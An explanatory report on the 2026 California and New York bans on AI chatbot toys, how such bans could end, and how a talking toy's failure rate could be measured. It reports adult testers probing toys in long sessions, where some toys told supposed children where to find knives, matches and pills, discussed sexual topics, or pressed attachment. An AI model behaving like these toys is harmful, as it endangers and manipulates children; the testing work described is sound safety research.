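# What It Would Take to Show That an Open-Ended Conversational Product Is Safe Enough to Sell

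## The bans on AI chatbot toys and the ways such bans can end

An AI chatbot toy is a doll, stuffed animal or small robot that talks with a child by sending the child's words over the internet to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In 2026 two American states temporarily banned the sale of these toys. California's governor signed a ban on September 10 that lasts until January 1, 2031, and New York's governor signed a five-year ban on November 24. A temporary ban like this is called a moratorium, and whatever must happen for it to end is its exit condition. In both states the exit condition is a date, after which the toys may go back on sale whether or not anyone has shown by then that they are safe.

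A legislature could instead write a ban that ends when somebody shows that the product is safe. This is hard to show for a chatbot toy because it is an open-ended conversational product, meaning that it accepts anything a user says and composes its own replies. Nobody can list in advance what will go into it or what will come out, so a laboratory cannot test everything a four-year-old might say to the toy as it can measure the lead in a toy's paint. Both laws leave open what evidence would be good enough to justify a sale.

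### How a chatbot toy works

Talking toys are older than language models. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The doll sent the recording to the company's servers, where software picked the most relevant answer from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Because the doll could answer only from this script, whatever the child said, a reviewer could have read every possible answer before the doll went on sale.

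Today's toys generate their replies instead of following a script. A microphone picks up the child's voice, in some toys only while the child presses a button, in others after a wake phrase such as "Hey Miko", and in at least one whenever the toy is on. Software turns the speech into text and sends it to a remote model, usually with the earlier turns of the conversation and the toy maker's standing instructions about what character to play and which subjects to avoid. The model builds a reply one fragment at a time, choosing each one, with some randomness, from those likely to follow everything before it. Filters may check the child's words or the model's reply and block or replace what they catch. A synthetic voice reads the result aloud. The industry calls the instructions and filters together "guardrails".

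Toy makers often rent the AI model from another company. FoloToy's teddy bear, Kumma, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default in 2025, and owners could switch models through a web page. Curio, which makes a stuffed rocket called Grok (no relation to the chatbot), disclosed only in its privacy policy that OpenAI and Perplexity AI might receive children's data. Murray and colleagues could not work out which models the rocket used. This matters for testing because what a toy says can change without any change to the physical toy.

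Testers cannot list everything a child might say to a toy. Suppose a child knows 1,000 words and speaks in ten-word sentences. There are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, such strings. Nearly all are nonsense, but if only one in a billion billion made sense, a trillion would remain, and checking one every second would take more than 30,000 years. The toy's reply also depends on the conversation so far, so testers would need to check whole conversations, which are far more numerous. They would also need to try each input more than once, because Murray and colleagues found that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. Speech recognition errors add inputs that no child ever spoke. Miko 3, a small wheeled robot, sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game, and started talking about the game to a user whose age was set to five.

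### What the toy tests found

Much of the evidence about these toys comes from two American non-profit groups that bought them and talked to them. PIRG bought four for its November 2025 report, each for less than $200. One, Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested. The other three were Curio's Grok, sold for ages 3 to 12; Miko 3, sold for ages 5 to 10; and Kumma, which had no stated age range. The testers wrote questions about risks they already had in mind, such as whether a toy would tell a child where to find knives, whether it would discuss sex or drugs, and how it would respond to a child who wanted to stop playing. They asked these questions at the start of a conversation and again in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour. PIRG consulted developmental psychologists about the method, but only adults took part in the tests.

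In short exchanges, all three toys mostly dodged questions on mature topics, although Kumma tended to give some information before changing the subject. They differed more on dangerous objects. Grok revealed little beyond where to find plastic bags, while Miko 3 told users where to find bags and matches, and Kumma where to find bags, matches, knives and pills. Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it was running a model from the French company Mistral instead of its default.

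Kumma, at least, did worse in long sessions. Running on GPT-4o, the bear discussed sexual practices in growing detail and introduced some that the researcher had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew. Grok kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3 avoided the problem partly because it retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so the researcher could not lead it gradually into such topics.

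One transcript like Kumma's is enough to refute a claim that the toy never talks this way, but we can learn very little from it about how often a child at home would hear such things. The testers picked their questions to find failures, and Murray and colleagues conceded that a child was unlikely to bring up the word "kink", which had set off one of the worst exchanges. They presented the answers as a sample of what the toys had said to them and did not estimate a rate.

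Kumma's withdrawal and return to sale is the closest thing the field has to a natural experiment in repair. A day after the PIRG report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear, according to the December 2025 article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Combs (2025) reported that the company made changes after an internal safety audit. The bear was back on sale by November 27, according to a photograph caption in The Star's *An AI toy bear speaks of sex, knives and pills* (2025). PIRG tested it again in December and found that it no longer gave lessons on matches and kink.

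It is encouraging that a maker can fix known failures in a couple of weeks, but a retest on the same two subjects checks the answers that FoloToy had most reason to fix. Better evidence came a year later, when PIRG's 2026 report covered seven chatbot toys. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) says that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. However, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) relays PIRG's finding that it had become harder to tell which model was producing the bear's conversation. Anyone who wanted to know whether the 2026 result would still hold in 2027 would first have to identify the model.

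Another maker's repair did not work. Alilo, whose plastic Smart AI Bunny is marketed for children as young as three, said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review after PIRG's tests that year. In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it told the testers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Both toys' filters grew less reliable as the conversation went on. The seven toys tested shared the same general design and faced the same testers, but their guardrails ranged from strong to very poor, so a verdict on one chatbot toy does not carry over to another.

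The most quoted number in the debate is 27%, the share of AI toy outputs that Common Sense Media, a children's media group, rated under its own rubric as not appropriate for children. The figure comes from the group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), published in January. Its researchers tested three toys, Miko 3, a Curio plush called Grem and a toy named Bondu, using child accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. Part of the testing followed set scenarios with specific questions, and part was free play, again by adult testers.

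That category is wide. It includes Bondu explaining to a supposed six-year-old what "420" means in cannabis culture, and Miko 3 suggesting a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window" to a supposed eight-year-old who liked jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. Most parents would rather avoid both, but only the second could put a child in hospital. Bondu also responded properly to a series of statements about self-harm and flagged them for the parent, but in the next exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals and flagged nothing.

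Common Sense Media's 27% is a share of replies, in sessions where adults were probing for trouble. The organization compared this figure with a poll in which 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate, and concluded that the actual rate is much higher. The comparison does not work, because the 4% is a share of families who noticed at least one bad reply, and a third of the parents polled were unsure whether there had been any. A toy could fail on 27% of a tester's questions but on only one in ten thousand of a child's ordinary remarks. It could also do worse at home than in the test, if children raise subjects that no tester thought of. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how the test questions relate to what children actually say.

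A Curio spokeswoman told Education Week that putting AI in front of children carries a heightened responsibility. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply to the publication (*'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'*, 2026).

### What California and New York enacted

California's SB 867, as signed and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to manufacture, sell or exchange any toy that includes a companion chatbot, or to offer one to a retailer. Existing state law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with adaptive, human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across many interactions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and plain voice assistants. A toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban is automatically repealed on January 1, 2031.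 The law does not provide for a study, a standard or a test that a product could pass.

The governor's office announced the signing of New York's law as bills S.9408A and A.11144B, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). The last Assembly print, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids making, distributing or selling a children's toy that contains an AI companion. It uses the federal definition of a children's toy, which stops at age 12, so a talking robot for fourteen-year-olds would be illegal in California and legal in New York. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. California leaves enforcement to injured people, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

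The New York ban starts on the ninetieth day after signing, which The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) calculates as February 22, 2027, and expires five years later. As in California, the printed bill does not tie the expiry to evidence.

An earlier version came somewhat closer. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2026, would have required four state offices, including the mental health commissioner and the attorney general, to report within four years on the risks and benefits of chatbot toys. The list of subjects was good, covering emotional attachment, effects at different stages of development, whether parents actually use the parental controls, and how the toys respond when a child's words suggest danger. The report would have gone to the governor and legislative leaders and been posted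 on a public website. But the draft ban also lapsed after five years regardless of what the report found or whether it was finished.

The later print does not require any agency to study chatbot toys before 2032. When the bill passed the Senate in June, *Sen. Gounardes' Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), from Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, still described an interagency task force that would examine the toys during the ban. *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, from the legislative tracker MultiState, also mentions a task force. Both descriptions probably go back to the March draft. Since the two chambers of New York's legislature must pass identical text, the Senate's version should match the Assembly print, which contains only definitions, the prohibition, the penalties and the dates. New York governors sometimes sign a bill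 on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterwards, so a study could still be restored that way.

### Why supporters wanted a pause

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), a California committee staff analysis for a June hearing, lists the supporters' reasons. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, argued that safety rules for this technology are in their infancy and that a pause would give them time to catch up. Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, wanted time for policymakers and experts to develop safety standards, transparency requirements and consumer protections. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California, which wrote that children "should not be the testing ground" for such products, put more weight on attachment. It argued that children build social and emotional skills through relationships with people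 and through imaginative play, while a companion chatbot simulates a relationship, and young children may not understand that no real person is talking to them.

The gravest cases in the committee's analysis are those of two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots that are not toys. The survey figures that the pediatricians cited, including that 33% of young people use AI companions for social interaction, also concern an older group. For toys and small children, the analysis relies on PIRG's 2025 transcripts, research about voice assistants and general developmental theory. These sources give reasonable grounds for worry but only limited evidence of how much harm the toys do. The supporters largely acknowledged this, since they argued that research had not kept pace with the product.

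Opposition to the California bill was narrow. The Civil Justice Association of California complained that the definition of a toy was too broad and that the bill restricted a new technology without clear, objective standards. The California Retailers Association asked that shops be liable only if they knew a product was illegal. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. In New York, the Dispute Index reports, the Toy Association opposed moratoriums in principle and favored studying the issue.

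Supporters of the ban asked for time to write standards, but the ban ends on schedule even if nobody writes any.

### Four ways for a ban to end

Bans can end under four main kinds of conditions, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if no one ever produces evidence about safety.

If a ban has an end date, it lapses on that date and sales resume. Legislators can extend it, and Gounardes's office said they would decide whether to do so when the five years were up. But an extension needs a new bill, majorities in both chambers and a signature, while letting the ban expire requires no action. An end date also gives manufacturers little reason to produce evidence. Excellent results in 2028 would not end the ban early unless the legislature chose to act on them, and a lack of results in 2031 would not extend it.

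A ban tied to a **completed study** ends when the report is finished. If the researchers never finish, because the money runs out or the agencies have other priorities, the ban continues. If they finish and conclude that nobody yet knows whether the toys are harmful, the ban still ends, because the only condition is that the report be finished. New York's March draft resembles this kind because it included a study, but its ban would have ended on a set date.

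An **adopted standard** ends the ban when a regulator or another named body issues rules that products must meet. This is the closest match to what Children Now asked for. If evidence is missing, the body can wait, which prolongs the ban, or adopt a standard based on whatever is easy to check, such as a reminder that the toy is not a person. Toys could pass such a standard and return to the shops while the harder questions remain unanswered.

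A ban that ends on a **finding of safety** stays in place until someone with the authority to lift it concludes that the product is safe enough. A lack of evidence therefore counts against the seller, and the ban can last indefinitely without anyone voting to extend it. Unlike a ban with an end date, it also has to specify who decides, on what evidence, and how safe the product must be.

Two federal bills fall at either end of the range. H.R. 8382, in the House of Representatives, would ban the toys with no end date, so that only a further act of Congress could bring them back. S. 5171, in the Senate, would require a study and an action plan and would ban nothing in the meantime, which is close to the approach that the Toy Association prefers. (In Maryland, a bill to regulate AI toys died, as Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* noted.)

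| Measure | What ends the restriction | If no evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 867 | A date: January 1, 2031 | Sales resume |
| New York, as printed | A date: five years after it takes effect | Sales resume |
| New York, March 2026 draft | A date, with a report due a year earlier | Sales resume |
| H.R. 8382 | Nothing in the bill | The ban continues |
| S. 5171 | No ban to end | Sales never stop |
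| Coalition letter to Amazon and eBay | Independent tests that show safety | The toys stay off sale |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | The ban continues |

The last two rows are proposals, not laws, and only they make the end of a ban depend on safety. On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s. According to Daily Voice, the coalition wants the toys kept off sale until independent testing shows that they are safe. Amazon first replied that it requires its sellers to obey the law. Ten days after the letter, Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that the company was removing many of the toys and introducing safety checks for future ones. Amazon thus moved toward a condition that neither state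 legislature had written, and it now has to decide what a toy must do to pass.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Such AI has much larger potential benefits and dangers than chatbot toys. The prohibition would stay in force until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because of the second requirement, which has no counterpart in the toy debate, a finding of safety would be necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban.

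Both proposals put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, but neither explains how to meet it. The letter to the retailers, as Daily Voice reports it, calls for independent tests that show safety. PIRG's tests were also independent, yet Kumma's good behavior in 2026 could count as a pass or only as a few hours of conversation without an incident. The Statement relies on consensus among scientists but does not define how much remaining risk they may agree to accept. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's toy research, told Daily Voice that the long-term effects of AI companions on young children will stay unknown until the first generation raised with them grows up. If a finding of safety has to cover those effects, no test that fits inside a four- or five-year ban can support it. Otherwise, somebody must specify which harms the finding covers and how rare they have to be.

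## What "safe enough" could mean

Nobody can test the claim "this toy is safe" because it doesn't specify what the toy is safe from, for whom, or compared with what. Murray and colleagues quote a testable requirement for an older hazard, that a children's toy in the United States must not contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. A laboratory can check whether a toy meets that limit. A talking toy needs an equally testable claim, but with more parts.

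### A claim that somebody could test

The example from here on is an invented product. A company wants to sell a talking bear for children aged 5 to 7. It expects to sell 100,000 bears and expects each child to have two conversations a day with one. The company proposes to claim that, when children aged 5 to 7 use the bear at home, the bear has no more than one serious failure per million conversations and is at least as safe as a chatbot on the family tablet. A serious failure is a conversation in which the bear does something on an agreed list of gravely harmful acts or omissions, such as explaining how to light a match or dismissing a child who says someone is hurting them.

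The claim specifies a hazard (the acts and omissions on the list), the users (ages 5 to 7), a setting (the home), a unit of exposure (one conversation), a threshold (one in a million) and a comparator for the bear's risk (the tablet chatbot). Changing any of these changes what the company has promised, even if the advertisement sounds much the same. If an average conversation contains 20 replies, for example, a limit of one failure per million replies would allow about 20 times as many failures as a limit of one per million conversations.

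The setting matters because a toy can do worse in long sessions, as Kumma did. Parents would learn little about an hour-long conversation at bedtime from a claim based on ten-minute chats. The company has to describe the bear's expected use, which is the mix of users, topics and conversation lengths once it is on sale.

### The hazards of a talking toy

The company's claim covers only harms that a reviewer could find in a conversation transcript. Critics of chatbot toys worry about at least five hazards, some of which don't show up in transcripts.

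| Hazard | When it shows | A suitable unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Often in one reply, sometimes only late in a long conversation | Conversations |
| Missed distress | In one reply, if the reviewer knows what the child said before it | Conversations in which a child shows distress |
| Emotional dependence | Over weeks or months | Children who use the toy for a year |
| Displaced play | Over weeks or months | Hours of play per child |
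| Data exposure | In the company's systems, perhaps without a single bad reply | Children whose recordings the company holds |

Harmful content is the easiest problem to catch. When PIRG's testers set the user's age to 5 and asked Miko 3 where to find matches, the robot suggested "in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace". Young children may well trust such an answer. *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*, an advisory from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, cites research in which 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed that Amazon's Alexa always tells the truth.

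To find missed distress, a reviewer has to compare the reply with what came before it. Common Sense Media's testers told toys that they were hurt, scared or possibly in danger. Some replies directed the tester to a trusted adult, others treated the danger as a game, and others refused to engage.

Emotional dependence is much harder to test for. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it answered "Of course". Bondu insisted "I'm real as your friend" to a tester who raised concerns about using it too much, and sent several follow-up messages when a tester ignored it. These replies show that the toys invite attachment, but not that any child has become dependent, since the testers were adults. The warning signs Common Sense Media gives parents, such as distress at separation from the toy or withdrawal from friends, take weeks or months to appear.

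Research on older users supports the same conclusion. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) reviews work in which psychological risk built up gradually over many turns and checks on single replies missed it. The paper also analyzes 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about AI harms and chatbot addiction. In 176 of the posts, the main theme was addiction, dependency or the displacement of relationships. That count doesn't show how common the problem is, because people go to an addiction forum to discuss addiction. The forums also don't record anyone's age. But the posts describe a kind of harm that a reviewer grading one reply at a time would miss.

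An AI toy could displace other play even if it never says anything wrong. A child with an ordinary teddy bear has to supply its voice and invent the story, and Fairplay worries that a toy that leads the conversation will stifle this kind of play. In Common Sense Media's poll, 63% of parents expected AI toys to affect traditional play time, and 28% expected a large reduction. To test these predictions, researchers would have to compare how children spend their days with and without the toy.

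A rate per conversation makes little sense for data exposure, because one breach could release the recordings of all 100,000 children. The company would need a separate claim about what it records, how long it keeps the recordings and who can access them.

### Matches and a sad child

Suppose a 4-year-old and a 15-year-old each ask where the matches are, and the toy gives both of them Miko 3's answer. The answer is useful to the 15-year-old, who probably wants to light a birthday candle, but the 4-year-old may start a fire. California's ban covers toys for anyone under 16, so it applies to both conversations, and no list of forbidden sentences can distinguish them. Murray and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, since what counts as inappropriate varies enormously between the ages of 3 and 12.

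Naming the users in the claim helps only if the toy can identify who is talking. A parent may have set the age on the account, but siblings share toys. The invented bear will end up in homes with 3-year-olds, so its maker has to either include them among the users or show that the bear handles them safely. A safe answer also depends on more than age. A 15-year-old who has just talked about wanting to hurt themselves should not be told where the matches are.

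The other hard case contains no forbidden content. A child tells the bear that nobody at school will play with her, and the bear offers a joke about penguins. Cambridge researchers have observed a real toy respond to a sad child in much the same way. A filter for dangerous words would find nothing in the bear's reply, and a reviewer who saw only the reply might give it full marks. Because the problem is what the reply left out, the reviewer needs a description of what a good one would contain, perhaps an acknowledgment of the sadness and a suggestion to tell a grown-up.

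Most people would say the penguin joke is a serious failure if the child had said that an adult was hitting her, but not if she had described a bad day at school. Somebody has to define a serious failure before the counting starts. The maker also cannot avoid the problem by having the bear refuse every emotional topic, because abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress, according to research that Zhu and colleagues review.

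### Standards of acceptable risk

A precise claim still leaves open how low the threshold should be. Courts, regulators and researchers have answered that question in several ways for other products.

The strictest standard permits a product only if it is not foreseeably capable of harm, a phrase from AB 1064, a California bill of 2025. This standard suits a product whose behavior people can inspect completely, such as the scripted Hello Barbie. A language model has some chance of producing almost any sentence, so anyone can foresee a bad one. If "capable" means "could ever", the standard rules out every open-ended product regardless of the evidence, along with ordinary products such as bicycles.

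Econlib, an economics reference site, reports that many experts think requiring essentially zero risk goes too far. Its example is a pollution standard based on an imaginary person who lives within 200 meters of an industrial plant for seventy years and stays outdoors all day. The equivalent for a toy would be a child who spends every waking hour trying to make the bear respond inappropriately. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to toy makers, because lonely, frightened and abused children do exist, and they are the most likely to bring the bear a conversation that it handles badly.

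British safety law requires a company to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows some risk to remain. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the Court of Appeal's test from a 1949 coal mine case. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

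The test might apply to the bear as follows. Suppose a second AI model that checks every reply would cost the company $300,000 a year, prevent 40 serious failures and save $100,000 in complaints and returns. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts such savings from the cost, so the net sacrifice is $200,000, or $5,000 for each failure prevented. The company must then judge whether that is grossly disproportionate, but HSE does not define "gross", and nobody has agreed on what it is worth to prevent a toy from ignoring a report of abuse. The company should probably buy the second model at $5,000 per failure, but it would have a case for leaving it out at $5 million.

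ALARP is good at forcing companies to adopt cheap precautions, but it measures effort more than results. If the best filter on the market still let through 10,000 serious failures a year, a company that had installed it could truthfully say it had done everything practicable. A regulator can fix this by also setting a maximum level of risk, but then has to justify that maximum on grounds other than practicability.

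One such ground is that the product's benefits outweigh its risks, a judgment that medical device law makes routinely. Murray and colleagues mention a study in which talking to a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, so educational benefits are at least possible. Fairplay considers the benefits of AI toys minimal. Even if they were large, this ground would be open to an objection from the separateness of persons, which Keating (2018) raises in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*. One person can sensibly accept the pain of an operation for their own later health. But when 99,000 children learn some new words and one child is harmed, the harmed child is not among those who benefit, and adding up the benefits and harms hides this.

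Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that, before anything goes wrong, each child shares in both the benefit and the risk. This is a fair answer when the risk falls roughly evenly, as it might with a choking hazard. It is weaker for a talking toy if, as Common Sense Media expects, isolated or anxious children are more prone to unhealthy dependence.

The remaining option is to let the public decide what risk it will accept. Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, proposed inferring this from history. On this view, society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its accidental deaths by trial, error and correction, so the risks people already live with can guide decisions about new ones. Starr treated voluntary and involuntary risks separately. The risk from a chatbot toy is hard to classify as either, because a parent chooses the toy and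 a child bears most of the risk.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked 76 people directly about the risks of 30 activities and technologies, and the participants generally judged the current risks unacceptably high. This counts against Starr's method, because people should have been more content if history had produced an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Sales figures for chatbot toys would be an even poorer guide to acceptable risk, because many parents do not know what the toys say to their children.

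Asking people is also difficult, because their sense of risk depends on more than the number of deaths and injuries. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. As in the 1970s, dread and unfamiliar effects explained much of how risky things seemed. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people. A chatbot toy is new, its effects may be delayed and scientists know little about them, so the public may well demand more safety from it than from a bicycle, even though people break arms riding bicycles. This seems at least partly reasonable, though some would call it a bias, because a risk that nobody has measured could turn out to be large.

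### No worse than what?

Many of these difficulties shrink if a product only has to be no worse than what it replaces. Nobody then needs to put a price on an injury or ask the public how much it dreads a risk. Automated driving is the best-developed example. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Its cars were involved in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

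According to Waymo's data page, the 94% reduction amounts to 47 fewer serious crashes. That implies about 50 for average human drivers over the same distance and about three for Waymo. The human rate is roughly one serious crash per 4.4 million miles, so Waymo's early record was too short to show whether it had fewer than human drivers. *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report, but even average human drivers would probably have driven a million miles without a serious-injury crash.

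The comparison works because miles driven is a common measure for Waymo's cars and human drivers, and because police and insurers have counted human crashes for decades. Waymo still had to match road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation, and its choice of comparison group is debatable because the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Its advantage over sober, alert drivers would be smaller, though 94% could shrink considerably and still leave Waymo ahead.

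Toys have no such records. Nobody counts how often babysitters tell 5-year-olds where the matches are. The choice of comparator changes only the size of Waymo's lead, but it can reverse the verdict on a toy. Suppose a chatbot on a tablet commits 20 serious failures per million conversations with children aged 5 to 7. (Like the bear, this number is hypothetical.) At one per million, the bear would have 95% fewer failures, and its maker could advertise a safety record comparable to Waymo's. But the bear is plainly worse than an ordinary teddy bear, which doesn't talk and so commits no such failures.

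The right comparison depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. With these invented rates, the bears would reduce the total number of serious failures if more than one in twenty of their conversations replaced a conversation with the tablet, and increase it if nearly all of them replaced silent play. There is little evidence on which activities the bears would replace. In Common Sense Media's poll, 23% of parents said they were likely to use AI toys instead of screen time, but screen time includes watching cartoons, where a child can't get an answer to a question about matches.

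A child's age helps determine whether to compare a talking bear with an ordinary toy or with a tablet. Murray and colleagues point out that older children may already reach the internet on a phone or tablet, while for younger ones a talking toy could be among their first ways to get information online. An ordinary toy is therefore the more natural comparison for a bear aimed at 5-to-7-year-olds, and a company that prefers the tablet comparison should have to show that children use its bear in place of a tablet. Even then, a bear that is no worse than a tablet chatbot may still not be safe enough if 5-year-olds shouldn't be talking to tablet chatbots either.

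### What one in a million permits

The company's strict-sounding threshold of one serious failure per million conversations still permits up to 73 serious failures a year across 100,000 bears. At two conversations a day each, those bears have 73 million conversations a year. If the company sells a million bears, the same threshold permits up to 730 serious failures a year.

A child who has 730 conversations in a year would face, on average, about a 1 in 1,370 chance of a serious failure. But if all 73 failures fell on the 1,000 loneliest or most troubled children, each of those children would have about a 7% chance of experiencing one, and the bear would still meet its threshold. A better claim would include a separate limit for conversations in which a child is in distress.

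Serious failures also don't always cause injuries, since a child who hears how to light a match may never try it. Ordinary toys offer a rough comparison. Murray and colleagues report at least 150,000 toy-related deaths and emergency-room injuries a year among American children aged 14 and under, and about 3 billion toys and games sold, which is about five cases for every 100,000 toys. The bear's conversations would add another five if about 7% of its 73 serious failures put a child in the emergency room. Nobody knows whether the true share would be 7% or a hundredth of that, and emergency-room records would miss some serious failures entirely, such as the bear answering a child's disclosure of abuse with a joke.

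Who may decide that 73 is acceptable? The company knows the product best, but it profits from a loose threshold. Parents can accept risks for their own children, as they do when they buy a bicycle, but they cannot see the failure rate, and the child next door may use the bear too. Scientists can estimate how often the bear fails and what happens to children afterwards, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many failures are worth accepting.

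That leaves a legislature, or an agency that acts on its instructions and has to explain its decisions in public. Either could reasonably choose 73, seven, or none. Whoever chooses should fix the list of serious failures and the threshold before the tests begin. Otherwise the company could look at the results and then propose a threshold that its bear already meets.

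## What testing can show when the inputs have no limit

Testers can't try everything a child could say to the talking bear, since even the ten-word sentences that make sense would take them thousands of years. But they can estimate how often the bear fails by drawing conversations at random from its expected use, much as a pollster estimates a country's opinions from a few thousand interviews. The pollster's margin of error depends on how many people answered and how the pollster picked them, and hardly at all on whether the country has ten million inhabitants or three hundred million. Likewise, the precision of the testers' estimate depends on how many conversations they draw, not on how many are possible. They won't know which of the untested conversations would go wrong.

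### Three million clean conversations

Suppose the bear commits a serious failure in a fraction p of its conversations, and the test conversations are independent of one another. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean conversations, testers can work out how large p could be before such a clean run became very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means a 5% chance:

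(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The company wants to claim no more than one serious failure per million conversations, so it needs about 3 million test conversations with no serious failures. With 300, it could claim only that the failure rate is no more than 1%. At a 1% rate, there would be 730,000 serious failures a year across 100,000 bears.

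The 95% means that if the true rate were above one in a million, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that this particular bear has a 95% probability of meeting the threshold, which would also depend on the evidence about the bear before the test.

A bear that meets the threshold can also fail the test. A bear ten times safer than the threshold requires would have only about a 74% chance of getting through 3 million conversations without a serious failure, so a sensible company would plan a longer test that allows a few serious failures.

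| Serious failures found | Conversations needed for a bound of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |

The company must choose its row before testing begins. If it extended the test after each failure until the total looked good enough, a bear that misses the threshold would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

### Why the real bound is weaker

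Three million conversations are too many for people to read, so the company would probably use another AI model to grade them. Suppose this grader misses 20% of serious failures. Because the test then detects only 80% of them, the company needs 3 million ÷ 0.8, or 3.75 million, conversations with no detected failures to establish the same bound. The company can estimate the miss rate by planting known failures among the conversations, but that estimate has a margin of error. If the grader misses 20 out of 100 planted failures, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 29%, which raises the requirement to about 4.2 million conversations.

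This correction works only if the planted failures resemble the real ones. A grader that looks for dangerous words would miss every reply like the penguin joke, and testing more conversations would not help it detect them.

The grader will also flag some good conversations by mistake. If it does this for 0.1% of them, a test of 3 million conversations will produce about 3,000 false flags, and people have to review them all. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours, which is manageable for a company. But any real failure would be mixed in with thousands of false ones, and if a tired reviewer dismissed it, the product would pass a test it should have failed.

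A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Before the bear goes on sale, nobody has a record of what children say to it. The company could use adults pretending to be children, a language model prompted to talk like a child, or recordings from another talking toy, but these all differ from expected use in ways that are hard to measure.

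A test can understate the failure rate when its mix of conversations differs from real use. Suppose hour-long bedtime conversations make up 1% of the test but 10% of real use, and the bear fails only in those. If it fails once per million conversations in the test, it would fail ten times per million at home.

The test conversations may not be independent either. Suppose the 3 million came from 1,000 real or simulated children, with 3,000 conversations each. If the bear fails repeatedly with certain children, perhaps those whose speech it often mishears, and never with the rest, the useful sample size is closer to 1,000 than to 3 million. A test with no failures would then show only that the bear would fail with fewer than about 3 in 1,000 children. Replies within a conversation depend on each other even more strongly, so it is better to count conversations than replies.

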